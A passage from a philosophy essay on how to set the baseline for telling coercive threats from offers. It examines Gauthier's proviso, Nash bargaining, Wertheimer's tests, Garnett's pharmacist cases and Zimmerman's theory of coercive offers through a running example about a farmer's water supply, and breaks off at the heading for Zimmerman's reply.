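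Removing P and holding fixed what everybody else actually did puts Q back at 10 in the pipe case, since R did not cut the pipe, but it fails in permissible worsening. There, the landowner upstream actually sold the water to P and not to Q. If the landowner's conduct stays fixed, Q has no water even without P, so the test does not count P's purchase as making Q worse off. The defender wants a comparison that lets the landowner sell to Q but forbids R to cut the pipe. This is reasonable, but the reason for it seems to be that selling water is legitimate and cutting pipes is not, so the choice of comparison depends on legitimacy rather than on what would have happened.

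Some agents are so involved in a person's life that it is hard to say what removing them would mean. A child would not exist without her parents, and if they had vanished at her birth, someone else would have raised her, or nobody would. A parent who says "finish your homework or sleep in the shed" makes an offer if the alternative is dying in infancy, but a threat if the alternative is an ordinary foster home. The same problem arises with Lyons's dictator. His subjects may well fall below 2 if no government replaces him, which makes every liberty he sells back to them a gain, but they stand at 10 if an average government replaces him.

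The American philosopher John Rawls thought that comparisons of this kind made no sense for a society as a whole. He did not want to work out how much better off people are in society "than they would have been had they not belonged to it" and then adjust their benefits to match (quoted in Lehning 1990, *Right constraints*). Lehning adds that people's talents are effective only in cooperation with others. For example, we cannot measure how society affects a violinist's welfare, because there is no particular level of welfare she would have had without instrument makers, teachers or audiences.

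### Gauthier's proviso

The philosopher David Gauthier built the most developed theory that uses an absence baseline, though he was writing about fair bargains, not coercion. He wanted to show that self-interested people who reasoned well would accept moral limits on what they do, because everyone gains from the cooperation those limits make possible. Whether someone gains depends on the starting point used for comparison.

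In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (1979), Gauthier at first held that justice governs how people share the gains from an agreement, but that the baseline for measuring those gains is neither just nor unjust. He tested this view with a story about a planet with two islands. The Purple People have managed their resources well, while the Green People have squandered theirs and are close to collapse. Only the Purples can cross the ocean, and they could wipe out the Greens without risking serious retaliation. One party among the Purples, the Hobbists, argues that the baseline is whatever would happen without an agreement. In that case, the best course for the Purples is to kill the Greens and take what they have, so there is nothing to bargain about. Gauthier thought this clearly wrong, but he admitted that he could not answer it without some constraint on the baseline itself, something like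 the proviso that Nozick had drawn from John Locke.

Locke said that people who take land or goods for themselves must leave "enough, and as good" for others. *Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) sets out a proviso that, in the wording Lehning treats as central, "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". It makes an exception for people who have no other way to avoid a loss of their own. P worsens Q's situation if Q ends up worse off than Q could have expected in P's absence. Failing to better Q's situation does not worsen it, so a stranger who drives a full tank of water past a farm in a drought does not violate the proviso.

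Under this rule, P cannot use the cut pipe to bargain with Q. The proviso requires full compensation for worsening, so P would have to restore Q to 10 and ask for nothing in return. If P mends the pipe in exchange for the task, Q is still 4 short. With created dependence, the result depends largely on what one counts as a single interaction. When P stops the deliveries, P only stops improving Q's situation. Over the whole of their dealings, though, Q has gone from 10 to 2, and P stands to gain a harvest from it.

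Gauthier argues that a self-interested P has reason to accept the rule because cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and to rely on ideology, entrenched history or one side's better technology. *Morals by Agreement: The Lockean Proviso* (2009), a blog post on his book, quotes a passage that describes baseline manipulation almost exactly. If someone seizes the products of my labour and then says "let's make a deal", Gauthier writes, I may have to accept, but "I will not voluntarily comply". He gives the example of masters who live off their slaves' work but spend a lot on guards. Both sides could gain from a bargain in which the slaves keep serving voluntarily, and the masters dismiss the guards and share some of the savings. Once the guards have gone, however, the former slaves have no reason to serve, because only the guards made them do it.

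This is a good argument against bargains in which the victim performs later, but it has less force when P collects first. If P mends the pipe on Monday and expects Q to bring in the harvest on Friday, Q may well stay at home. So P will ask for the harvest on Monday and mend the pipe on Friday. Q's unwillingness to comply once the pressure is off then does P no harm.

### Damage done before a bargain

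Bargaining theory shows how much P can gain by moving the starting point. Suppose P and Q can make a deal worth 24 between them, and each has 10 without it, so the deal adds 4 to their total. The disagreement point is what each side gets without a deal (bargaining theory calls it the "no agreement position", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. When they can divide the value freely, his solution splits the gain evenly, so each gets 12.

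Now suppose that, before they talk, P spends 1 to lower Q's disagreement point from 10 to 2 by doing damage that P will undo if they agree. Without an agreement, P has 9 and Q has 2. With one, they share 23, because P has used up 1 of the 24. The gain from agreeing is 23 − 11 = 12, or 6 each, so P ends with 15 and Q with 8. Q is better off agreeing, since 8 is more than 2, but is worse off than if P had never turned up. P ends with 15 instead of 12, even after spending 1.

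The general rule, when the sides have a total of S to divide and disagreement points of p and q, is that P gets

S/2 + (p − q)/2.

Each point of damage to Q's disagreement point therefore moves half a point from Q to P. Damage of 8 brings P 4, so P would profit from it at any cost below 4. This depends on P being able to undo the damage. If P could not, the damage would also reduce the total to 15. P would then get 11 and Q 4, and P would have done better to leave Q alone.

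If they measure instead from the original 10 and 10, P gains nothing from the damage. They have 23 to divide, 3 more than they started with, so each side gets 11.5. P ends up with half a point less than it would have had without using 1 point on sabotage. If the rule also deducts that whole point from P's share, P gets 11 and Q gets 12.

P might not need to do any damage in advance. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's bargaining theory to threats with a model in which each side first commits itself to what it will do if they fail to agree, and then they bargain from the point that these commitments fix. Suppose P commits to spending 1 and lowering Q to 2 if the talks break down. The disagreement points are again 9 and 2, but P has spent nothing yet, so there is still 24 to share. P gets 15.5 and Q gets 8.5, which is half a point more for each than if P had done the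 damage first. On the expected baseline, the commitment is a threat and the advance damage leads to an offer, even though the outcomes are nearly the same and both sides do slightly worse with the advance damage. Advance damage is still useful if nobody would believe P's commitment, or if P would rather not have made a threat.

Gauthier rejected disagreement points of this sort. In his chapter on the initial bargaining position, he rejected the threat point favoured by the economist John Harsanyi, where each side may hurt itself in order to hurt the other more. He also rejected the economist James Buchanan's proposal to start from whatever people would do if they did not cooperate. Buchanan's starting point would exclude some pure sabotage, because nobody spends 1 to hurt a neighbour without gaining something by it. But it would include theft. If P takes Q's crop because P wants the crop,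 Q's loss is part of what happens without cooperation, and P may bargain from there. The proviso excludes both the theft and the sabotage.

Gauthier's case for this is strongest when Q can retaliate. Suppose each side can give up 1 to lower the other's payoff by 8, and they then bargain from the resulting position. Each cell lists P's result first.

| | Q does no damage | Q damages P |
|---|---|---|
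| **P does no damage** | 12, 12 | 8, 15 |
| **P damages Q** | 15, 8 | 11, 11 |

Whatever Q does, P gains 3 by doing damage, and the same is true of Q. If both follow this reasoning they finish at 11 each, when they could have had 12. So both would do better under a rule that made them measure from 10 and 10, because the rule takes away the reason for the damage. (If they can simply commit to threats, as in Nash's model, equal threats cancel out and each gets 12 without spending anything. The waste comes from having to act.)

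If Q has no way to hurt P, only the left-hand column remains. P gets 15 by doing damage and 12 by holding back, so P would lose 3 by following the rule. Gauthier conceded much of this. According to the post on the proviso, he ends the chapter by limiting the proviso to relations between equals, and he grants that people will acquiesce in an unfair deal that reflects past coercion if it is better than nothing. The post adds that because a state has far more force than any of its subjects, the argument seems to make it rational for the state to coerce them in ways that would be irrational between citizens.

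Lehning thinks the proviso lacks support even among equals. Gauthier's theory derives morality from agreement, but it needs people to have rights before the bargaining can start, so those rights are not themselves the product of any agreement. Lehning finds Gauthier's justification closer to begging the question than to a conclusive argument. This may be a little harsh, since the table above shows that equals have a reason to want some rule of this kind. But it doesn't show that the rule has to measure from the other party's absence, because any starting point that neither side could move would stop the sabotage just as well, including one that favoured P.

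The farmer who depends on a neighbour's goodwill for water is more like the Green People than like the neighbour's equal. Mutual advantage gives the neighbour no reason to use 10 as the baseline. If the neighbour ought to use it anyway, that must be because Q has some claim, either to the water or to being left alone.

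## Comparing with what people are entitled to

If Q, the farmer, has a claim to the water, we can measure P's proposal against that claim, regardless of how little Q has come to expect or how Q would have fared without P. The main advantage of this moral baseline is that P can change Q's circumstances without changing what P owes Q.

### Wrongs do not lower the baseline

When P cuts the pipe, Q falls to 2. But P had no right to cut it and now has a duty to mend it for free, which would return Q to 10. P's proposal leaves Q at either 6 or 2, both below 10, so it is a threat, just as it would have been if P had named the task before cutting the pipe. The damage may also raise the baseline, because P owes Q compensation for the week without water. If that is worth 1, Q is entitled to be at 11.

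Comparing with what people are entitled to gives the right answer in several cases that were difficult for the absence baseline. A man who pulled Q out of a river thirty years ago still has no right to shoot him, so his demand for Q's wallet is a threat. P has a duty to mend the pipe even though another neighbour would have cut it on Tuesday. The travelling plumber owes Q nothing, and so makes an offer. Lyons's debtor owes Q the money, and his dictator owes the subjects their liberties. According to Zimmerman, Lyons himself explained the coercion in those two cases by what the debtor and the dictator ought to do.

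The comparison has to include P's past conduct as well as P's present duties. Suppose P cuts the pipe and then gives away all the money that could have paid for the repair. P can now buy the parts only by selling the harvest that Q is to bring in. Most people think nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so if we ask only what P ought to do from today, P may leave the pipe broken until the harvest is in, and the proposal is an offer. We can avoid this result by asking how well off Q would be if P had always acted rightly, but then we need to know how far back to go. If P cheated Q out of a field twenty years ago and today offers Q a job at a fair wage, Q is worse off, with or without the job, than if P had never cheated. Anyone who doesn't want to call the job proposal a threat has to explain when an old debt lapses, or why it doesn't affect a new deal.

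### Wertheimer's three tests

The fullest defence of a moral baseline is *Coercion* (1987), by the American political philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who drew on how courts handle claims that someone signed, confessed or broke the law under pressure. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, describes his three tests for setting the baseline. The statistical test uses the normal and predictable consequences of Q's present position, so it is the same as the expected baseline. The moral test uses what morality requires. The phenomenological test uses how Q sees or feels the proposal.

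The tests can disagree. Suppose P finds Q drowning and proposes to rescue Q for ten thousand dollars. Under the statistical test, this is an offer, because Q would otherwise drown. Under the moral test, it is a threat if P ought to rescue Q for free. The result of the phenomenological test depends on how Q perceives the proposal at the time.

That last test gives P plenty of room for manipulation. On the day P cuts the pipe, Q still thinks they are entitled to the water and will probably see P's terms as a threat. After a year without water, Q may see the same terms as an offer. If P lets Q believe that frost broke the pipe, Q may see the terms as a kindness immediately.

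Wertheimer thought that the right test for coercion depends on the purpose. For example, pressure that invalidates a confession may not relieve someone of all responsibility for an act. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his analysis seems to require the moral baseline for the questions people care about most, such as when coercion is wrong and when it reduces the victim's responsibility.

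On his theory, P coerces Q only if P's proposal is wrong and Q is morally entitled to give in to it. Kiener illustrates the second condition with someone who may damage a car to keep his arm from being cut off, but may not kill a person to save his flowers from being trampled. Zimmerman had already suggested a way to do without this condition. People can plead duress more easily for a lie than for a killing, but we can explain this equally well by saying that both the liar and the killer were coerced, and that the killer had a stronger duty to resist.

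In the cut pipe case, both conditions seem to hold as long as only P can mend the pipe. If the plumber would mend it for a fee that costs Q only 1, Q could be at 9 without P's help and would have much less reason to give in. P's proposal would be just as wrong, but a court might enforce Q's promise.

*Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness* defends a similar theory, based on duress in contract law. P's pressure must in some way compel Q to agree, and it must be wrong for P to compel Q. The two conditions must also be independent. If P's proposal were wrong simply because it compelled Q, the second would add nothing to the first.

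### The two pharmacists

Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, adapts a pair of cases from Wertheimer to show why many philosophers define coercion partly in moral terms. In each, a patient urgently needs medicine, and a pharmacist refuses to hand it over for less than fifty dollars. The first pharmacist runs a private business, and the price is reasonable and easy for the patient to afford. The second works for a public service that requires her to dispense the medicine free, and she wants the money as a kickback. Both patients pay, but only the second could justifiably ask for his money back because the pharmacist coerced him. The two pharmacists do much the same thing, so the difference seems to be that the second patient already had a right to the medicine.

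A critic could point out that the expected baseline also separates the two, since public pharmacists normally hand over the medicine for free. Garnett accepts that such cases probably always differ in some non-moral way, but he suggests that this difference matters only because a moral one goes with it.

We can test this by changing what is normal. Suppose the corrupt pharmacist has taken kickbacks for so long that nobody in town remembers getting medicine free. Every patient now expects to pay, so by the expected baseline she is making an offer. But her patients can surely still ask for their money back, since the only change is how often she has done wrong. This case, in which the proposer has manipulated the expected baseline, is probably the best evidence for the moral one.

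On the definition Garnett draws from these cases, P coerces Q only if P proposes to violate a right that Q has all things considered, so a right that other considerations outweigh is not enough. If P keeps Q out of a walled garden until Q signs a contract, P restricts Q's freedom of movement, but the contract is still valid.

### Harm within one's rights

In permissible worsening, P has bought the water fairly and, on the usual view of property, need not sell it. Q could be at 2 even if P did everything morality requires. P's proposal is therefore an offer relative to both the moral baseline and the expected one.

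The result is stranger if P speaks before buying. "Do the task or I'll buy up the water" is a threat relative to the expected baseline. But P may either buy the water or leave it, so Q might end up at 2 or at 10 without P doing anything wrong. On Garnett's definition, only a proposal to violate a right coerces, so the baseline is 2, the lowest level at which P may leave Q. The announcement is then not a threat either. P no longer gains anything by buying before speaking, but only because neither order counts as coercion.

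This seems too generous to P. Zimmerman borrows Lyons's example of a donor who has supported a college for years and will stop unless it admits more women. The donor has no duty to give, and the demand may well be just, but Zimmerman thinks this is obviously a coercive threat.

Nozick's rule, by which Q's preference picks the baseline when the expected and moral ones differ, gives the right answer here. Q will normally prefer the higher of the two, so the rule amounts to

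baseline = the higher of what Q can expect and what P owes Q.

If we assume that P has no duty to sell the water or to keep giving it away, the rule has these results:

| Case | What Q can expect | The least P owes Q | Baseline | P's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful worsening | 2 | 10 | 10 | Threat |
| Permissible worsening, P speaks before buying | 10 | 2 | 10 | Threat |
| Permissible worsening, P speaks after buying | 2 | 2 | 2 | Offer |
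| Created dependence, P speaks when ending the supply | 12 | 2 | 12 | Threat |
| Created dependence, P speaks a week later | 2 | 2 | 2 | Offer |

The rule protects Q against a proposer who can lower only one of the two figures. But if P owes Q no more than 2, P only needs to lower what Q expects, which P can do by buying the water or ending the supply before naming the task.

### Entitlements that the proposer can alter

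The figures for created dependence rest on the assumption that P may stop giving at any moment. Many people would disagree, because P let Q rely on the free water while the well silted up. If P should at least have given Q enough notice to clear the well, the baseline is 10, because Q would have been back at that level when the supply ended. P's terms leave Q at 8 or 2, so they are a threat. If P had a duty to continue the supply, the baseline would be 12 and the terms would again be a threat.

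But P may be able to prevent such a duty from arising. Suppose P attaches a card to the first delivery saying that the supply may stop at any time. Q reads it but, with free water from the tap, stops maintaining the well anyway. Q now has a much weaker complaint if P cuts off the supply without notice. P has lowered the moral baseline with one sentence, at a time when Q had no reason to object.

P can exploit promises and customs in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether breaking a promise violates a right, as breaking a contract does. If it does not, P can promise Q water, refuse to sign a contract, and then break the promise without violating a right. Now suppose that whoever has water in the valley has always shared it during droughts, and that people are entitled to a share only because of this custom. P stops sharing and encourages others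 to do the same. After enough dry summers, nobody expects a share any more, and it becomes hard to argue that anybody has a right to one. When an entitlement depends on what people expect, P can lower the moral baseline by lowering the expected baseline.

The corrupt pharmacist could also get the law changed. Suppose she persuades the health ministry to let public pharmacists charge fifty dollars and keep the money. The next patient has the same need and pays her the same amount, but the pharmacist is now in the same position as the private one.

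A defender can reply that legal rights differ from moral ones. This is a good reply in the slave owner's case, since no statute could give him a moral right to beat anyone. The reply is less clearly good in the case of the medicine, because the patient's right to free treatment seems to come from the law that set up the public service. If a law can create such a right, a later law can presumably take it away.

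A better reply is that people with the power to change entitlements also have duties about how they use it. For example, they should give notice and should not write rules for their own profit. We could then compare P's proposal with the entitlements Q would have had if P had used this power properly. The pharmacist still makes a threat on that comparison, because she should have had no part in writing the new rule. But this reply requires an account of how people may change one another's rights, and we can see that a robber makes threats without such an account.

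### Duties that people dispute

Even when P has changed nothing, people may disagree about what P owes. Throwing someone overboard violates her rights, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether refusing an easy rescue does too. If it doesn't, a passer-by can demand an exorbitant sum to rescue a drowning swimmer without threatening her. People who agree about what happened could therefore disagree about whether the passer-by made a threat.

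People disagree in the same way about the farmer. Some think that anyone who controls the whole supply of something others need must sell it at a fair price. If P has to go on selling water at the old price, the baseline in permissible worsening is 10, and P's demand for the extra task is a threat. This duty would protect Q, but like Frankfurt's conditions, it would not distinguish P from a landowner who had always owned all the water.

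It may be unfair to blame the moral baseline for these disputes. Kiener notes that defenders of non-moral accounts often admit that they cannot directly explain when coercion makes consent invalid. They may have to add a judgement about whether the pressure was legitimate or how bad the alternatives were. A court deciding whether the swimmer owes the ten thousand dollars may well then face the dispute about rescue again. Still, a proposer looking for leverage has a reason to operate where people disagree about duties, because the proposal will then count as an offer on some respectable moral view.

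### Using coercion to judge a system of rights

A more general objection is that the moral baseline makes some arguments about coercion circular. Dominiak's *Libertarianism, Freedom and the Problem of Circularity* describes the libertarian version. A transfer of property is valid only if the owner chose it freely, and a choice forced by someone else is not free. But on the libertarian view, one person forces another only by violating that person's property rights. So to know whether Q freely agreed to bring in P's harvest, we have to know who owns the water, which depends on whether its earlier owners sold it freely.

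The definition can avoid circularity if we trace ownership back, one transfer at a time, to someone who took water that nobody owned, and use a separate theory to decide whether that person was entitled to take it. But we cannot then use the absence of coercion as evidence that the system of ownership is just. For example, a defender of P might argue that the arrangement is fair because Q agreed freely, and that Q agreed freely because P owned the water. That argument does not answer a neighbour who doubts that anyone should own a whole valley's water.

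Zimmerman made this complaint about wages. Nozick had argued that a worker who must take a bad job or starve still chooses voluntarily, provided that everyone else has acted within their rights. Zimmerman replied that, on this view, the old argument over whether capitalism coerces workers would be entirely about those rights, and once people had settled what the rights were, they would have no reason to care about coercion. Zimmerman (2002), in *Taking liberties*, extended the criticism to liberty in general, which becomes "derivative" once rights are part of its definition. Garnett also sees some merit in the worry that coercion can't be a basic moral concept if it is defined by rights.

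The choice of baseline also affects practical arguments for free markets. Cato Unbound's *Coercion as a Political Concept* (2007) points out that economists who argue that exchange benefits both sides already rely on an idea of free exchange. The sale of the repair to the farmer benefits both sides if we start counting after P has cut the pipe. To exclude that sale from free exchange, an economist needs a view about whether P had a right to cut the pipe.

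The philosopher Matt Zwolinski, in *Are Markets Coercive?*, adds that people who define coercion in terms of rights cannot use it to explain why competition is better than monopoly, because on their view neither involves any coercion. This is the problem with permissible worsening on a larger scale. He also rejects the opposite view, which he finds in the American legal theorist Robert Hale. In 1923 Hale argued that property is coercive because it lets owners exclude others with the backing of state force. But people can also exclude others from using their bodies, so by the same logic someone who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. Zwolinski proposes to identify coercion without mentioning rights and then ask how much it matters. On his view, coercion in a company town is a serious concern, while coercion in a competitive market with a decent safety net often isn't.

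The circularity is a much smaller problem when people already agree about the rights in question. For example, nobody defends the corrupt pharmacist by questioning whether patients should own their medicine. The circularity matters most in permissible worsening, where the question is whether P should be able to acquire so much power over Q by buying things.

### The man whom the state rightly imprisons

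The political philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to definitions of this kind with the example of a justly imprisoned criminal. The guards violate none of his rights by keeping him in, so under such a definition nobody forces him to stay. But he plainly has to stay, because the door is locked whether or not his sentence is just.

Laws raise the same difficulty for threats. In one of Garnett's cases, a new law sets a fair penalty for drunk driving, and a man who often drives drunk stops doing so to avoid it. He has no right to escape a fair penalty, so by the moral baseline the law does not coerce him. Many people would call this a clear case of coercion, though a justified one. The legal philosopher William Edmundson welcomed this result of moralized theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the result follows from both Wertheimer's theory and Vinit Haksar's. Since Haksar's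 theory does not use a baseline, the difficulty comes from the moral condition rather than the comparison.

Defenders can reply that the driver is under pressure, but that this pressure doesn't change the moral standing of what he does. If he signs up for a course in return for a lower fine, he is still obliged to attend. Berman thought that claims about coercion matter morally only when they bear on wrongdoing, blame or consent, and for those purposes it seems right not to count the driver as coerced. Garnett accepts a moral definition for those purposes but adds a second concept for the ways coercion makes a person's life go badly.

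This is a reasonable answer to a question about contracts, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know how much control P has over Q. P could buy up the water and get every farmer in the valley to bring in P's harvest, year after year, and might never count as coercing any of them under the moral baseline.

### Whether a broken duty explains the wrong

Zimmerman also thought that the moral baseline fails to explain what is wrong with coercion. Coercion is wrong unless something justifies it, and a theory should help to explain why. He considered a utilitarian explanation, that P frustrates Q's desire to stay in his previous situation, and a Kantian one, that P uses Q's preferences as a mere means to P's own ends and ignores Q's ability to set ends of his own. On the moral baseline, the wrong is instead that P breaks a duty he already had. The slave owner ought to spare the slave unconditionally,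 but does so only on a condition. Zimmerman agreed that this is wrong, but denied that it explains what is wrong with coercing someone. He added that Nozick needs a second explanation for cases that use the expected baseline, because P may have broken no duty in them.

Suppose two neighbours cut Q's pipe. One refuses to mend it under any circumstances, and the other refuses unless Q does a particular task. Both break the same duty to repair the pipe, so the broken duty alone can't explain why only the second tries to coerce Q.

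A defender can accept this and still keep the moral baseline. Getting people to act by appealing to their preferences is not wrong in general, since employers do it whenever they offer wages. Perhaps it becomes wrong when the inducement P offers already belongs to Q. The baseline then helps to identify such proposals, and the Kantian explanation gives the reason P should not make them. But this reply does not apply when P has bought the water, since the inducement then belongs to P.

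### Making leverage itself a wrong

The moral baseline could cover that case if we hold that an otherwise permissible act becomes wrong when P does it to gain leverage. P may buy water to irrigate an orchard, but not to make Q depend on P. If P buys it to make Q dependent, P owes Q what Q would have had without the purchase. The baseline then goes back to 10, so P's proposal is a threat.

Kiener describes a related view about blackmail. Reporting a crime is legitimate, but threatening to report it unless the criminal joins a clinical trial connects two things that ought to be separate. Applied to the farmer, this view implies that P does wrong by making the water depend on the harvest. But neighbours often exchange unrelated favours, and it is hard to object to all such exchanges. P could also get around the rule by charging a very high price for the water and then offering Q paid work on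 the harvest. The repair therefore works better if it concerns P's reason for buying the water, not the terms on which P sells it.

This requires a moral theory on which an agent's purpose can make an act impermissible. Philosophers such as T. M. Scanlon and Judith Jarvis Thomson have argued that it usually can't. On their view, a bad purpose reflects badly on P, but Q has the same complaint whether P wanted the water for an orchard or for leverage.

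The House of Lords took a similar line in *Bradford v Pickles* (1895). Edward Pickles interfered with water that ran under his land towards the city of Bradford's supply, and the city alleged that he did it to make the city buy him out. The judges held that a bad motive did not make a lawful use of his property unlawful. The German civil code forbids people to exercise a right when their only possible purpose is to harm someone, but P has another purpose, to get the harvest in.

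A bad purpose returns the baseline to 10 only if it wrongs Q in particular. Someone who gives money to a hospital to humiliate a rival may act badly without owing the rival anything. Q must have a right that others not deliberately make Q dependent on them, and the remedy for violating that right must be to restore what Q had.

The theory also has to explain this right without appealing to coercion, or it will lose the independence that *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness* requires. If buying the water is wrong because it lets P coerce Q, and P coerces Q because buying the water was wrong, the explanation is circular. A Kantian might again say that P is using Q's need as a tool, but would also have to show why an ordinary employer isn't doing the same. A contractualist, who judges acts by rules that nobody could reasonably reject, has a more promising answer. People have good reason to reject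 a rule that lets their neighbours buy up necessities for leverage. A ban would burden buyers little, since they could still buy whatever they meant to use.

That argument does not cover cases where P gains power over Q by accident. If P bought the water for an orchard and only later noticed how much Q would do to get some, the purchase broke no such rule, and the baseline stays at 2. The same is true if P gave away water out of kindness and thought of the harvest only after Q's well had failed.

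## Offers that coerce because the proposer has blocked something better

When P buys the only other water supply, Q loses it regardless of whether P wanted leverage over Q or simply wanted to plant an orchard. Zimmerman based his theory of coercion on facts of this kind, holding that an offer coerces when P has kept Q from something much better. He had rejected the moral baseline because he thought that a broken duty doesn't explain what is wrong with coercing someone, so he needed another way to show that the slave owner coerces the slave by proposing to spare him a beating. He kept the expected baseline, accepted that the owner makes an offer, and denied that only threats coerce. Stevens also concluded that some offers coerce, but his argument doesn't establish which ones.

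### The conditions for a coercive offer

In Zimmerman's account, a robbery victim facing a gun would rather lose her money than her life, so in handing over the money she does what she most wants to do. But she doesn't want to face the choice at all, and Zimmerman thinks this frustrated desire makes her unfree. The slave has a similar desire. He welcomes the owner's proposal because he would rather choose between a task and a beating than be sure of a beating, but he would much rather not be a slave.

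In general terms, P's offer coerces Q if:

1. Q prefers having the offer to being in the situation Q would normally be in without it.
2. Q strongly prefers some other starting situation to the present one.
3. That other situation is feasible when P makes the offer.
4. P actively prevents Q from being in it.

Condition 1 makes the proposal an offer, and the other three make it coercive.

The word "strongly" excludes trivial cases. Zimmerman thought that any coercive proposal, whether a threat or an offer, must leave Q considerably better off complying than refusing. Someone who pays after hearing "your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" has not been coerced. Zimmerman was unsure about a man who pays $199 to keep ink off a $200 white blazer, and he doubted that anyone could say exactly where the threshold lies.

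The feasibility condition excludes situations that history, technology or economics rules out. It is harder to apply when an option is possible but expensive. Freeing a slave may cost the owner a great deal, but it is still feasible. An employer who could pay more only by ruining himself, however, might fairly say that a better wage was not feasible. Under Zimmerman's rule, P's costs count against feasibility if P is merely failing to give Q something, but not if P is actively keeping Q from it. We therefore can't always tell what is feasible until we know what P is preventing, so the account relies mainly on the prevention condition.

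### Two factory owners on an island

Zimmerman illustrates prevention with a pair of cases he owed to the philosopher Stephen Stich. A factory owner kidnaps Q and abandons him on an island beach, planning to return the next day and offer him a job. The factory jobs are much worse than those Q could get on the mainland, but without one he will starve. The owner of the island's only other factory, who had no part in the kidnapping, sees Q's plight, gets to the beach first and makes the same kind of offer.

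Both owners make genuine offers, because Q would rather work than starve, and Zimmerman grants that both exploit Q. But he thinks only the kidnapper coerces Q. An owner exploits Q by taking advantage of his weak position, whatever caused it. Coercion requires limiting Q's freedom, which was already limited when the second owner made his offer. Zimmerman therefore counts two wrongs against the kidnapper, who made Q dependent and then offered him an unfair wage, whereas the second owner only offered the unfair wage.

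Zimmerman considers three reasons for thinking that exploitation is itself a kind of coercion. The first is that Q would be just as stuck if a storm had washed him ashore. That is true, but it shows only that Q is unfree, not that anybody coerced him. The second is that exploitation can invalidate a promise. If P pushes Q into deep water and demands Q's life savings for an easy rescue, Q's promise to pay is void. Zimmerman thinks it is probably just as void if P just happens to be passing, because the terms are so grossly exploitative, but it doesn't follow that the passer-by coerced Q. The third is that, according to some philosophers, failing to help can be as bad as harming. If they are right, the two factory owners may be equally to blame without being guilty of the same thing.

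According to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg first required a coercer to have intervened in the victim's options, but later allowed that a lecherous millionaire may coerce a woman who desperately needs money, even though he did nothing to cause her need. Zimmerman would say the millionaire exploits her. The distinction between coercion and exploitation seems worth keeping even if the millionaire is as bad as any kidnapper, because it affects what each man should do to put things right. The kidnapper must take Q home, whereas the second factory owner may owe Q only a better wage.

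### Quieter ways of blocking

P can prevent Q from having something in ways other than kidnapping. Lyons's dictator takes away his subjects' liberties, and Lyons's debtor keeps Q's money. A slave owner who stops a slave from going free also does this, even if someone else did the enslaving.

Zimmerman also imagines that P, knowing Q cannot swim and is going boating, removes the life jacket from its compartment. The boat capsizes, and P offers an easy rescue in return for Q's life savings. Zimmerman thinks the offer coerces Q because P removed the protection Q would have had, even though P did not throw Q into the water and may not have expected the accident.

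Zimmerman was inclined to think that a speculator who corners the market in penicillin coerces the patients who need it. If a seller instead becomes a monopolist because everyone else's penicillin is destroyed through no action of hers, and she charges the same outrageous price, he thinks she exploits her patients but doesn't coerce them. The two sellers make the same proposal to patients with the same need, and differ only in how they became the only seller.

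The editor's two car cases test whether an account like this can avoid relying on morality. Both of P's offers to return a car in exchange for a task seem to meet all four conditions, and the only obvious difference is that Q had bought one car and stolen the other from P. Zimmerman admitted that he was unsure about the stolen car, but added that even a firm intuition against him would not settle the matter. He thought that if his theory best explains why coercion is wrong, we may have to give up some intuitions, though not too many. This is reasonable as a general rule, but the editor chose these cases to isolate the point in dispute, so a doubt about them counts for more than a doubt about an odd example.

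### Wages and whole markets

Zimmerman devised his account to find out what would make a wage offer coercive. He suggests that many workers in the early mills of eighteenth-century Europe had been better off in their villages before landowners enclosed the common land. A mill's job offer was coercive as long as some village institutions survived and the capitalist class prevented people from going back to them. Later there may have been a period when workers were better off than they would have been in the villages, but industrial socialism was not yet possible. Wage offers would not have been coercive by that comparison, because no better alternative outside capitalism was feasible. Whether they are coercive today depends partly on whether a workable socialism is feasible, which Zimmerman did not try to settle.

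It can also be hard to say who is preventing the worker from getting something better. In a competitive market, a worker who loses one employer's offer can get the same wage from another, so no single employer seems to be blocking a better option. Zimmerman answers by imagining that the whole practice of offering the market wage is absent, not just one employer's offer. Employers may also act together to block alternatives, for example by breaking unions or lobbying against them. Zimmerman later accepted that he had paid too little attention to people whom circumstances force into a job when no particular person or group coerces them.

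The difference between preventing a better alternative and declining to help create one can be hard to see. In one of Zimmerman's examples, a conglomerate decided to close a steel plant in Youngstown, Ohio, and a group of workers and local supporters tried to buy it. A study indicated that the plant was essentially viable, but nobody would lend the group the money. Zimmerman left open which of the two the people who controlled the capital had done.

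### Alexander's objection

Alexander, in *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers* (1983), argued that this uncertainty affects nearly every offer, because Q would always strongly prefer to own all of society's wealth, and P actively prevents that. Suppose a university offers Alexander $10,000 a week to teach. He would much rather write himself cheques on the university's bank account, and the university actively stops him. The job offer is therefore coercive by Zimmerman's conditions. By the same conditions, the innocent factory owner coerces Q because he would stop Q from seizing the deed to the factory, and the seller with the natural monopoly coerces her patients by keeping them from grabbing the penicillin.

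The feasibility condition doesn't obviously help. Alexander asks what we should treat as fixed and what as open to choice when we decide what is economically or historically possible. If a socialist distribution of wealth is possible, capitalists prevent workers from having it. But a capitalist distribution is possible too, so by the same reasoning a socialist society prevents would-be capitalists from getting rich, and its wage offers to them are coercive.

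Zimmerman thus needs to distinguish preventing something from merely not producing it. Alexander could see only three ways to do this:

- *Acts and omissions.* P prevents by acting and fails to produce by not acting. But the innocent factory owner acts when he guards his safe, and Zimmerman doesn't want to count that as coercion.
- *Rights.* The factory owner may keep Q out of the safe because the contents belong to him. This gives the right answer, but it makes coercion depend on property rights, which Zimmerman wanted to avoid.
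- *A world without P.* P prevents Q from having something if Q would have had it in a world without P.

The last of these is the absence baseline again, and Alexander thought its consequences were unclear. A factory that P built would not exist without P, but land would. If two people divide an island equally, each keeps the other from having all of it, so under this baseline each could coerce the other just by offering a job.

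### Zimmerman's reply

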